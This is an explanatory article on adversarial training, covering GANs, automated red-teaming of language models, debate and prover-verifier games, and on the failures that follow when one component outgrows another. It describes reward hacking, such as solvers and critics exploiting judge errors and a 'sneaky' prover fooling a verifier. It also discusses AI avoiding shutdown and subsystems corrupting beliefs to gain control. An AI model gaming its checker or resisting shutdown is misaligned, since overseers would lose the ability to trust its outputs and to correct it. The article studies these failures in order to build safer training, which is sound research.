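# Adversarial training setups that fail when one component outgrows the other

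## How training one component against another works

In an adversarial training setup for machine learning, one component gains when another loses, or gains by getting past another's check. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, in which one neural network makes images and a second tries to tell them apart from real photographs. Language model developers have since used the same idea, having one model attack another's safeguards or two models argue against each other before a third. The opponent is there to check a component or improve it, but the setup can fail once one side becomes much stronger than the other.

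### The vocabulary of training

A learned component is a program, now almost always a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower a score, called a loss, or to raise one, called a reward. The gradient gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the score, and so shows which way to adjust it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes the usual cycle as a forward pass, which produces predictions and their loss, and a backward pass, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the gradient is zero, the weights do not change, however badly the component performs.

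Reinforcement learning is used when nobody supplies the correct output. The component acts and receives a reward for the result, and training makes better-rewarded actions more likely. In most of the setups below, the reward comes from a checker, which is the component whose judgement sets the reward or determines what gets accepted. The optimised component is the one trained to do well by that judgement. Either may be frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the other trains.

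When two components train against each other, each one's score depends on the weights of both, so there is no single number to minimise. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, explains that the solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of settings at which neither component could improve its score by changing only its own weights. There is no general guarantee that neural networks trained this way will reach one.

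### Three families

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to tell real samples from generated ones and teaching the generator to raise the probability the discriminator assigns to its samples. At equilibrium, the generated samples follow the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every sample. The generator never sees the real data and learns about them only through the discriminator. Goodfellow therefore calls this a kind of reinforcement learning, but a strange one, partly because the generator has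 access to the gradient of its reward as well as the reward itself.

The second family sets an attacker against a defender. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before others do, and *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model as the attacker. It wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (weights) answered them, and a smaller classifier scored the answers for offensiveness. Only the attacker was trained, but later designs train the defender as well. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both parts. It rewrites a request to get past the safeguards, then answers the rewritten request, and a separate model judges the answer. Some of the requests are harmless, and the defender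 loses points for refusing those, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses two separate models and updates them in turns, freezing one while the other learns. Co-training means updating both opponents during one run, and self-play is the case where one model, or copies of it, takes both sides. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden behaviour.

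The checker in these designs is a third component that does not learn, and any guarantee depends on how accurate its ratings are. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their basic game the defender answers every prompt safely, where "safely" means that the reward model rates the answer as safe.

In the third family, the components being trained direct their outputs to a judge or verifier. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of two debaters arguing over where a person should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater trains to win, and a human judge picks the winner without having to survey everything relevant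 to the choice.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this built at Google DeepMind for mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. One debater writes a solution and the other, the critic, attacks it. A smaller frozen model then judges eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the first debater receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model plays both debaters and learns from both roles.

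Prover-verifier games also train the checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues train one large model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince a small verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. Each round begins by training the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the provers of earlier rounds. This training requires problems with known answers, which the debate judge does not need.

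### Why designers use opponents

Developers automate the attacker partly to get more attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker that the company uses on its own models, says that human red-teamers find valuable examples but cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs. In Perez and colleagues' study, the comparison set of questions by paid human adversaries held 2,598 conversation openers, while the language model wrote half a million. Of the model's questions, 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply.

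An opponent that learns also keeps its examples useful as the other component improves. OpenAI trained its attacker alongside a collection of defenders, rewarding the attacker for each valid failure and the defenders for resisting while still completing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. A frozen defender doesn't create that pressure. Perez and colleagues trained their attacker against one using reinforcement learning. With the weakest penalty they tried for drifting from its starting point, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible". This narrowing of output to a few kinds that work is called mode collapse. It also happens in GAN generators, and it means that a large set of examples may not be varied.

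Debate has a different appeal, which is that an opponent can point out what a weak judge would have missed. Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as an analogy. A novice cannot tell whether a superhuman program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program plays against the first until the game ends, the novice only has to count the score. Whether arguments in ordinary language work this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether false claims are harder to defend than to refute.

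### Two ways an imbalance breaks a setup

The capability gap between two components is the difference in their strength, which researchers measure by size, computing power, accuracy on a task or a rating from repeated contests. A wide gap can harm training in two ways, which need different remedies.

One side loses its learning signal when the other wins so reliably that the loser's reward or gradient no longer shows how to improve. In the training setup of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker makes a group of attempts at each objective. Each attempt is encouraged or discouraged according to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt out of eight succeeds, with a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training moves towards what worked. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed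 equally, every reward equals the average and the group contributes no gradient. For this reason Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone before co-training begins, so that the defender does not dominate, and they add a separate reward for the quality of the attacking prompt. GANs can lose the signal too, since a discriminator that rejects early samples with near certainty can leave the generator almost no gradient.

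The other failure is exploitation of the checker, which most of the literature calls reward hacking or overoptimisation. A learned checker makes errors, and training finds the ones that raise the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose at first and then fell. Larger imitations gave better results, but the size of the language model made little difference: a model of 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one of 1.2 billion. A component can apparently outgrow its checker through enough optimisation, without being any bigger.

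Definitions of this failure vary in strictness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the term overoptimisation for cases where raising the checker's score strictly lowers true performance. Kenton and colleagues count it as reward hacking when the judge's verdicts agree less and less with the correct answers. A broader definition that includes cases where true performance merely stalls is more practical here, because a score that keeps rising after performance stalls already misleads developers.

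Both failures can occur in a single run. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won on almost every problem. This looks like one side simply being too strong, but the critic won by writing long critiques that the judge favoured for their length. Checking whether the verdicts are right distinguishes the two failures. A discriminator that correctly rejects every bad sample may still leave the generator nothing to learn from. A judge that rewards length gives wrong verdicts, so its opponents get plenty of training signal, but it pushes them in the wrong direction.

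A discriminator that outgrows the generator is easier to notice than a generator that outgrows the discriminator. MathWorks' *Monitor GAN Training Progress and Identify Common Failure Modes* recommends plotting the scores of both networks to diagnose such problems, and this works when the discriminator has run ahead. Fuge (2025), in *GAN Training Pitfalls*, trained small GANs to reproduce a ring of point clusters. When the discriminator learned a hundred times as fast as the generator, the final losses were lopsided, at 0.394 for the discriminator and 2.226 for the generator. When the generator learned ten times as fast, the losses were 1.370 and 0.731, close to the 1.382 and 0.697 of a run that went well. Yet the generator's samples scored 0.34 on a measure of diversity, against 4.61 in the good run. The losses were similar because a discriminator that outputs one half for every input produces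 losses of about 1.386 and 0.693, and it does this both when the generated samples are perfect and when it has learned nothing.

With language models, a failing run can look even better, because the score rises. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver against the judge with no critic, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They could detect the fall only because their problems had reference answers, which they had kept out of the training. On tasks without such answers, the run would have looked successful.

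Loss of learning signal is easy to spot only if you look at the losing component. An attack success rate near zero may mean that the defender is strong or, equally, that the attacker stopped learning early.

### Whether balance is required

The obvious advice is to keep the two components evenly matched, and many practitioners follow it. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that the discriminator must stay well synchronised with the generator. Kenton and colleagues call balancing critical, and they capped the length of critiques to achieve it, which somewhat limited what the critic could explain.

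Goodfellow later argued against the advice in his 2017 tutorial. He wrote that nobody had compellingly shown such balance to be desirable or feasible, that it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, and that the right way to fix a vanishing gradient is to change the loss. The good run in Fuge fits that view: its discriminator learned five times as fast as its generator, under a constraint on how abruptly the discriminator's output could change. This is weak evidence because the runs differed in several settings. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, an institute that studies the theory of AI alignment, prefer designs that do not rely on their parts being similarly powerful, a property they call robustness to relative scale.

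The disagreement is over whether all adversarial training setups need balanced components or only some do, such as those with an unsuitable loss or a checker that is easy to exploit. The answer may well differ between the two failures, since a new loss can restore a missing gradient but doesn't stop a checker from accepting wrong answers.

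## The argument that safety should not depend on evenly matched parts

In *Robustness to Scale*, a short post for AI safety researchers, Garrabrant (2018) argues against relying on evenly matched parts. He wants a proposed AI system to stay safe, or at least fail gracefully, when its capabilities change, and he distinguishes three ways they might change.

A system is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on its being too weak to cause trouble. Designers can check this by imagining that the system reaches the highest possible value of whatever it optimises. Garrabrant describes a system restricted so that the best way to do its task has a welcome side effect. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears. A system is robust to scaling down if its safety does not depend on its being powerful enough. Garrabrant imagines a system that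 predicts what people would approve of and acts only on that. It behaves well if its predictions are perfect, but a weaker version makes errors, which can multiply when predictions build on one another, until the system is pursuing what looks like a random goal.

Robustness to relative scale means that safety does not depend on a system's parts being similarly powerful. Suppose one part, the suggester, proposes plans and another, the verifier, checks them for problems. If developers strengthen only the suggester, it may find plans that pass by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses. This can happen without either part malfunctioning, since the verifier still catches every fault it caught before.

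Demski and Garrabrant gave the idea a larger role in *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays on agents that are part of the world they act in, which MIRI published later that year. Any real agent consists of parts, and the parts may work against each other. In a deliberately crude example, one subsystem optimizes only for accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may raise its measured success more by corrupting the beliefs than by acting well. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own intelligent parts unless its designers have a strong argument that it always can.

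Nobody would build an agent like that on purpose, but they give reasons why developers might end up with one. Dividing a task creates parts with narrower goals, such as a part of a house-building system whose only goal is to build stairs. It is hard to tell such a part to do its job without also giving it a reason to convince the rest of the system that it has done so. Developers who search a large space of programs for one that performs well, as in machine learning, may also find one that pursues a goal of its own.

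They illustrate imbalance with the GAN, whose training can fail when one network becomes too strong and the training signal vanishes. A generator that receives no gradient stops improving, and its developers can throw it away, which is close to failing gracefully. A suggester that has outgrown its verifier fails less safely, because it produces unacceptable plans that look acceptable.

### What the argument assumes

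The argument applies to a design only if its parts gain strength at different rates. Garrabrant expects large differences because he thinks AI is very early on an S-shaped curve of capability. That is a reason to expect fast progress, which creates a gap only if one part improves faster than the other. A commenter on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi, doubts that this will usually happen, especially in adversarial training, where developers train both parts by the same approach. The doubt is reasonable, but similar training does not guarantee evenly matched parts. Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated early runs even though the same model played both debaters.

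The argument also requires the optimised part to search for whatever passes the check, good or bad, and adversarial training setups build in an incentive to do so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR AI, separates this incentive from the ability to exploit a checker. It rates popular approaches to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in which a "helper" system assists in training or checking the main one. Imitation learning received a medium rating for ability but a low one for incentive, because a system that learns by copying examples gains nothing by fooling the helper. The ratings are subjective, but they put many approaches at high risk of exploitation and none at zero. FAR AI worries more about flaws in the helper than in the main system, because a flawed helper can affect the goals the main system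 learns.

Finally, the checker must have errors that the optimised part can reach. MIRI's essay gives an argument that watching a system's behaviour can never rule such errors out. Suppose developers want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. They cannot understand the code, so they watch the output. Among all programs of length *L*, some print 1 for a very long time before their first 0. The longest such wait is a form of the Busy Beaver function, BB(*L*), which grows faster than any computable function. To be certain about a program of length *L*, the developers would have to watch it print BB(*L*) ones. Averaging over all programs of that length does not help, because the number of programs grows only exponentially, so BB(*L*) divided by that number still outgrows every computable function.

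This result concerns arbitrary programs, and trained networks may be far better behaved. It rules out certainty from observation alone but gives no estimate of how often a real checker fails or how hard the failures are to find.

Experiments can test this argument, but each kind tests only part of it. Training runs with GANs, or with attackers and defenders, can show whether one side becomes stronger than the other. Training a solver or a debater against a judge shows whether optimisation finds the judge's errors. Contests between finished models measure the effect of a gap in strength, but usually neither model has trained against the other, so the contests leave out most of the search for an opponent's errors. Attacks on models in public use reveal errors that survived adversarial training. Proofs about debate instead state conditions under which a weak judge would be safe from a much stronger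 debater.

### Yudkowsky's stricter rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, would rather designers avoid the contest. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website to which he contributed many of the AI entries, proposes that an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. Similarly, someone building a toaster does not put in one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and then how to guard it.

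If the plan is for an AI to look for a way onto the internet and find none, the designers are relying on having thought of every route, but the AI's search may cover strategies they never imagined. Even if the search finds nothing, it uses computing power. Yudkowsky still wants opposing measures as a fallback, just as engineers put a containment shell around a nuclear reactor though their plan is to avoid a meltdown.

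In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky turns this attitude into a test, which asks whether an AI would do harm if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would, its safety depended on a guess about its limits, and the designers should treat that as a bug, however remote the scenario. Similarly, if NASA learned that an alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket, it would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a century. A design in which programmers watch for sudden gains in capability and press a pause button depends on them reacting in time. Yudkowsky prefers an AI that pauses by itself whenever it gains a capability that nobody has yet approved.

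Both rules are about how an advanced AI should behave, so applying them to training takes some interpretation. They count against a finished system that is safe only while a checker keeps defeating another part of it, but much less against red-teaming during development, where the developers want the attacker to succeed and don't have to release it. Self-play is harder to classify because the same model learns both to attack and to answer users.

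The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to follow the principle in full, which Arbital calls a major open problem. An AI that values having an off-switch may still prefer that nobody press it. If it wants the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, it has a reason to keep them from wanting to. A capable enough general search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to avoid shutdown, since an AI can't fetch coffee when it is off. The principle gives developers a standard to aim for, but they have to train systems before anyone can meet it.

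### Whether the parts have goals and the gaps go unnoticed

Demski and Garrabrant also posted this part of *Embedded Agency* on the forum LessWrong as *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the opening argument seems to assume that subagents compete because they try to optimise long-term goals. A subagent could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. When Shah writes a post, for example, he treats it as a subgoal and rarely thinks about his wider aims, yet he does not recheck every word or pack as much information as possible into each sentence. He suggested that this might be because such a strategy would be unfamiliar, so he would judge it by his overall goals, or because his goal of writing a good post has a time limit built in.

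Shah added, as a nitpick, that the bigger flaw in the crude two-part agent is that its belief-forming part cannot see the agent's actions. He thinks seeing them would be the easiest way to tell self-deception from good behaviour.

Neither Demski nor Garrabrant answered Shah in the thread, but Garrabrant did answer a reader who asked how a belief-forming subsystem could be too strong. He wrote that, in an extreme case, the subsystem might distort its beliefs slightly to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying whatever is surprising. He called this "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go off in some random direction than to fail because a part that programmers had put in gained too much power and steadily pursued its assigned goal.

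Shah's objection seriously weakens the picture of an agent at war with itself. It weakens the case against adversarial training setups that rely on balance less, because their designers create the conflict on purpose. A solver can learn what a judge wrongly accepts without having long-term goals, as long as it is rewarded each time the judge accepts its answer. His suggestions are still useful as remedies, since limits on time and actions also restrict what a strong component can do to a weak one. Kenton and colleagues, for example, capped the length of critiques.

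Another commenter, nostalgebraist, defended such limits from experience with ordinary machine learning. One of his models could only choose which of a set of items to show a user. He argued that not much could go wrong if a superhuman intelligence replaced the model but was limited to the same output. A reader called Davidmanheim replied that if designers cannot give a subsystem the full objective, it will pursue the wrong thing however intelligent it is. Both points can hold, because a narrow output limits the harm a system can do but doesn't make its choices right. The defence also weakens as the output gets richer, since a debater that writes whole arguments has far more ways to mislead a judge than a program that picks items from a list does.

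In the comments under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one participant, whom another calls Paul, considers whether a system should stay safe even if one subsystem became omniscient and the others did not. He thinks this would be nice to have but ambitious. He doubts that it matters much, because he expects the AI systems that design new ones to notice if massive differences in power arise. He also anticipates the objection that if a design fails at a large enough gap in power between subsystems, there is little reason to trust that the real gap is small enough. He finds this unconvincing where designers can say fairly precisely what gap is small enough.

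The reply was that a system that becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead should detect this, then limit that part or suspend itself. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, because both rely on somebody measuring the gap between the parts, which is difficult in present training setups. Model size was a poor guide to the gap in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and balanced losses were a poor guide in Fuge's.

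### Whether an evaluator must withstand every possible plan

A more fundamental objection is that no practical agent considers every possible plan. A person deciding how to spend an afternoon, for example, thinks of two or three possibilities and picks one. If an agent did consider every plan and chose the one with the highest score, its evaluator would have to be right about all of them, since any plan with an inflated score might win.

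An evaluator that is adequate for one agent could be useless for another that searches through more plans. Suppose that one plan in a million fools the evaluator into giving it the highest score. An agent that draws three plans at random for each decision will meet such a plan in about three of every million decisions. An agent that draws a million plans for each decision will meet at least one in about 63 per cent of its decisions.

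A stronger form of the objection concerns what the agent wants. An agent that wants a sound bridge has no use for a forged inspection certificate, even if it knows the forgery would pass. Only an agent that wants the certificate itself has a reason to study the inspector's blind spots. On this view, evaluators need to withstand worst-case search only because developers chose the agent's goal poorly, and they should instead give it the goal they have in mind.

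There are two good answers to this. First, considering only three plans gives no protection if the process that generated them already tends to produce plans the evaluator overrates, as it might after long training on the evaluator's scores. Second, developers have to get the agent to want sound bridges. If they train it with an inspector who sometimes passes forgeries, the agent may come to value certificates, or bridges that merely look sound. The evaluator's errors then distort the agent's values during training, before it makes any plans of its own.

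In adversarial training setups, the checker supplies the reward while the other component is still learning. Training can reinforce only what the current model happens to produce, so it is not a worst-case search. If a trick for fooling the checker turns up once in a billion attempts, a run of a million attempts will probably never find it. A trick that turns up once in a thousand attempts will appear early, and each reward will make it more common. The checker therefore has to withstand the tricks that training is likely to reach. This standard is lower than perfection, but it rises as the optimised component improves or trains for longer.

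Developers can also repair the checker during training by collecting outputs that fooled it and training it to reject them. A weaker checker then needs more rounds of repair, but it does not necessarily ruin the result. This method works only if someone can recognise the bad outputs, using either reference answers or human judgement that the optimised component cannot also fool. It is therefore less dependable on the tasks where developers most want a stronger model's help.

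Garrabrant does not insist that every design be robust to relative scale. He wrote his post to explain the concept, and he allows that developers may choose to build a system without the property, provided they realise they are doing so. Because the property is very hard to achieve, they may have to depend on systems that lack much of it and take care not to push them too far. MIRI's essay says such developers should have a strong reason to think they are at the right scale. Developers who train a solver against a judge therefore need to know when to stop, and they cannot tell this from the judge's score alone.

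## What happens in image generators when one network gets ahead

GANs are the best-studied case of one component outgrowing another. Researchers have a good understanding of the mathematics behind what each network optimises, and they have deliberately let each network get ahead of the other. Changing the loss can restore most of the training signal that the generator loses when the discriminator gets ahead. It helps much less when the generator gets ahead, and training still depends on the discriminator catching up.

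### The objective and the ideal discriminator

Write *x* for a real image, *z* for the random noise and *G*(*z*) for the image that the generator makes from it. *D* is the probability, according to the discriminator, that an image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues defined the original GAN by a single quantity, which training the discriminator raises and training the generator lowers:

min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

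Here E means an average over many images, and the logarithms are natural. The quantity is high when the discriminator accepts real images and rejects generated ones.

An image with probability density *p* in the real data and *q* in the generator's output contributes *p* log *D* + *q* log(1 − *D*) to the discriminator's objective, where *D* is the discriminator's score for that image. Setting the derivative, *p*/*D* − *q*/(1 − *D*), to zero gives the best score against a fixed generator, *D* = *p*/(*p* + *q*). An image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output should therefore get 0.75.

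Putting this answer back into the objective shows what the generator minimises. Let *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, an even mixture of the two distributions. The objective becomes

−log 4 + KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. KL(*p* ‖ *m*), for example, is the average of log(*p*/*m*) over images from *p*. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap at all. Against an ideal discriminator, then, the generator minimises a Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the objective falls from 0 when there is no overlap to −log 4, about −1.386, when the match is perfect.

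In theory, the discriminator should be as far ahead of the generator as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each step improves the generated distribution directly. Real training can change that distribution only through the generator's weights, a case the proof does not cover. In their experiments, they updated the discriminator just once for each generator update. Training it to completion every time would have taken too much computing power, and on a limited set of images it would have overfitted, learning the peculiarities of its examples.

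### How a winning discriminator cuts off the gradient

A discriminator computes an unbounded number, the logit *a*, and converts it into a probability, *D* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵃ). The generator improves by changing its images so that the logit rises. With the original loss, log(1 − *D*), the gradient with respect to the logit is −*D*. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.001, that gradient has size 0.001, and the generator barely changes. Probabilities are usually this low early in training, when generated images look nothing like real ones.

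Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to minimise −log *D* instead. The gradient is now −(1 − *D*), which has size 0.999 for the same image, almost a thousand times larger than before.

| Probability given to a generated image | Gradient size, log(1 − *D*) | Gradient size, −log *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The original generator loss makes the largest corrections to images that already fool the discriminator, while the alternative makes the largest corrections to images it rejects. Both losses have the same equilibrium.

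*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) shows that the alternative loss has drawbacks. With an ideal discriminator, its gradient is that of KL(*q* ‖ *p*) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Because of the minus sign, part of the update pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term also heavily penalizes images that look fake, but only lightly penalizes leaving out kinds of real image.

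Suppose the real data consist of two equally common kinds of image, and the generator makes one perfectly and never makes the other. KL(*p* ‖ *q*), which maximum-likelihood training minimises, would be infinite. KL(*q* ‖ *p*) is only log 2, about 0.69, and subtracting the Jensen–Shannon part leaves about 0.26. Arjovsky and Bottou think this explains why GANs that train successfully tend to make good-looking images with too little variety.

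### When real and generated images barely overlap

The change of loss doesn't fix a more basic problem, which is that the generator gets no gradient if the discriminator's output is flat around every generated image. The gradient that reaches the generator's weights is a product, and one of its factors is how much the discriminator's output changes when the image changes slightly. That factor is zero wherever the output is flat.

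Arjovsky and Bottou argue that this is the normal case. A generator that turns 120 random numbers into a 128 × 128 colour image can reach only a thin set of at most 120 dimensions, in a space with 49,152. Real images probably occupy a thin set too. Two such sets almost never coincide over a sizeable region, just as two curves drawn at random may cross but will not share a stretch of line. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, and it is constant around almost every real or generated image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then log 2 however close the two sets are, so it does not measure the generator's progress.

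A trained discriminator is only approximately perfect. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if its combined difference from a perfect one in output and slope is less than ε, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than *M*ε/(1 − ε), where *M* depends on how strongly the images respond to the generator's weights. At ε = 0.01 the bound is about 0.0101*M*, and it shrinks to zero as the discriminator improves.

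They checked this on a standard image GAN after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100 per cent, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. This happened even with the generator from 25 passes, whose samples were remarkably good. In what they call the best case, the generator's gradient under the original loss fell by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations. Freezing the generator was enough to let the discriminator get this far ahead.

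With −log *D*, the gradient grew instead of vanishing, but it also became noisy, and updates based on it made the samples noticeably worse. The noise arises because this gradient depends on the discriminator's slope divided by its output, and near a perfect discriminator both are almost zero and consist mostly of error. If the two errors are independent random noise, the ratio has infinite variance and no preferred direction. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but the noisy gradients in the experiment are consistent with their analysis.

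Their remedy was to add random noise to both real and generated images, so that the two distributions overlap and the ideal discriminator has a slope between them. The idea is still in use. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey of ways to speed up image generators, describes the same failure when the distributions don't overlap, and a method called DiffusionGAN that adds noise to both sets of images before the discriminator compares them.

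### When the generator gets ahead

A generator that trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator fails in another way. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that it may turn many different noise inputs into the same image, a form of mode collapse they called "the Helvetica scenario". Against a fixed discriminator, a generator does best by producing only the images with the highest score. If one picture of a dog scores 0.7 and everything else scores 0.6, adding variety lowers the average score. Once the discriminator learns to reject that dog, the generator can switch to another image, and the two networks may keep reacting to each other without the samples ever becoming varied.

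Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) directly compared the two imbalances in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. Their model, BigGAN, was the largest GAN trained at the time, and it tended to collapse late in training. They went back to a point before a collapse, froze one network and kept training the other. When they froze the generator, the discriminator remained stable and its loss drifted slowly towards zero. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed immediately and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3.

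A loss that high means the discriminator was scoring ruined images as overwhelmingly real. The generator was exploiting a discriminator that had been giving useful feedback moments earlier. The discriminator's judgements were reliable only for the kinds of image the generator had recently been making.

Mode collapse can also occur when neither network is ahead, because the original objective only requires the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones. The discriminator may do this with a single boundary. The generator can then lower its loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary, and it gains nothing by spreading them over the different kinds of real image.

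### A discriminator built to be ahead

If a discriminator that gets ahead causes problems because the divergence goes flat, designers can choose a measure that doesn't. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) used the earth-mover (or Wasserstein) distance. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

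"Wasserstein GAN" uses two parallel vertical lines to compare the earth-mover distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Real points lie on the line through 0 and generated points on the line at position θ. The earth-mover distance is |θ|, so it falls steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when θ is 0 and log 2 otherwise, so its gradient is zero whenever the lines are apart and can't be used to move the generated points toward the real ones.

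A mathematical identity lets a discriminator estimate the earth-mover distance between two sets of images, which nobody can compute directly. The discriminator now outputs a score instead of a probability, and its training maximises the average score on real images minus the average score on generated ones. The only restriction is that the score may not change faster than a fixed rate as the image changes. In the example, with θ positive, the best discriminator scores each point as the negative of its horizontal position. The slope of this score has magnitude 1 everywhere, so the generator gets an equally strong training signal whether θ is 5 or 0.005.

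More training therefore makes the discriminator's gradients more reliable. Arjovsky and colleagues updated it five times for each generator update, and they write that designers no longer need to balance the capacities of the two networks. They tested three generator designs on pictures of bedrooms. A standard design worked with both kinds of GAN. When they removed its normalisation layers and kept the number of filters constant, the ordinary GAN failed to learn, while the Wasserstein GAN still produced recognisable samples. A plain network not specialised for images produced lower-quality samples under both losses, and under the ordinary loss it also suffered considerable mode collapse. They saw no mode collapse in any of their Wasserstein runs.

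The loss also fell as the images improved, which it does not reliably do in an ordinary GAN. This helps with noticing an imbalance, since little could be learned from the final losses in Fuge's runs.

Arjovsky and colleagues limited the discriminator's slope by forcing every weight to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, traced poor samples and failures to converge to this weight clipping. They replaced it with a penalty on the size of the discriminator's gradient, and could then train many kinds of network, some 101 layers deep, with almost no tuning.

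The Wasserstein GAN is good evidence that the two networks don't always need to be balanced, but only when the discriminator is the one ahead. It deliberately uses five discriminator updates for every generator update. This imbalance is safe, and the protection against mode collapse holds when the discriminator is close to its optimum. A generator that outpaced the discriminator would again be training against an out-of-date score.

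### Why BigGAN collapsed late

Brock and colleagues tried the Wasserstein GAN loss on a larger model, BigGAN, with gradient penalties and some retuning, but training became unstable after a few thousand iterations. They used another loss instead and updated the discriminator twice for each generator update.

"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" reports that using larger networks and more images per update greatly improved results but made training unstable. One measure of quality was the Inception Score, which rises when an image classifier recognises the samples confidently. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the score reached 166.5, against a previous best of 52.52. The baseline model had trained for a million iterations without collapsing. With eight times as many images in each update, training collapsed after 732,000 iterations. When the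 number of weights in both networks was also roughly doubled, it collapsed after about 295,000. Enlarging the two networks in proportion therefore did not keep training stable.

Collapse took only a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues tried to prevent it by returning to a checkpoint from ten or twenty thousand iterations earlier and changing the settings. Raising either network's learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) caused immediate collapse, as did lowering only the discriminator's. Lowering the generator's learning rate could delay collapse, in some cases by more than 100,000 iterations, but the samples then stopped improving or slowly got worse. Giving the discriminator extra updates either did nothing or crippled training in the same way.

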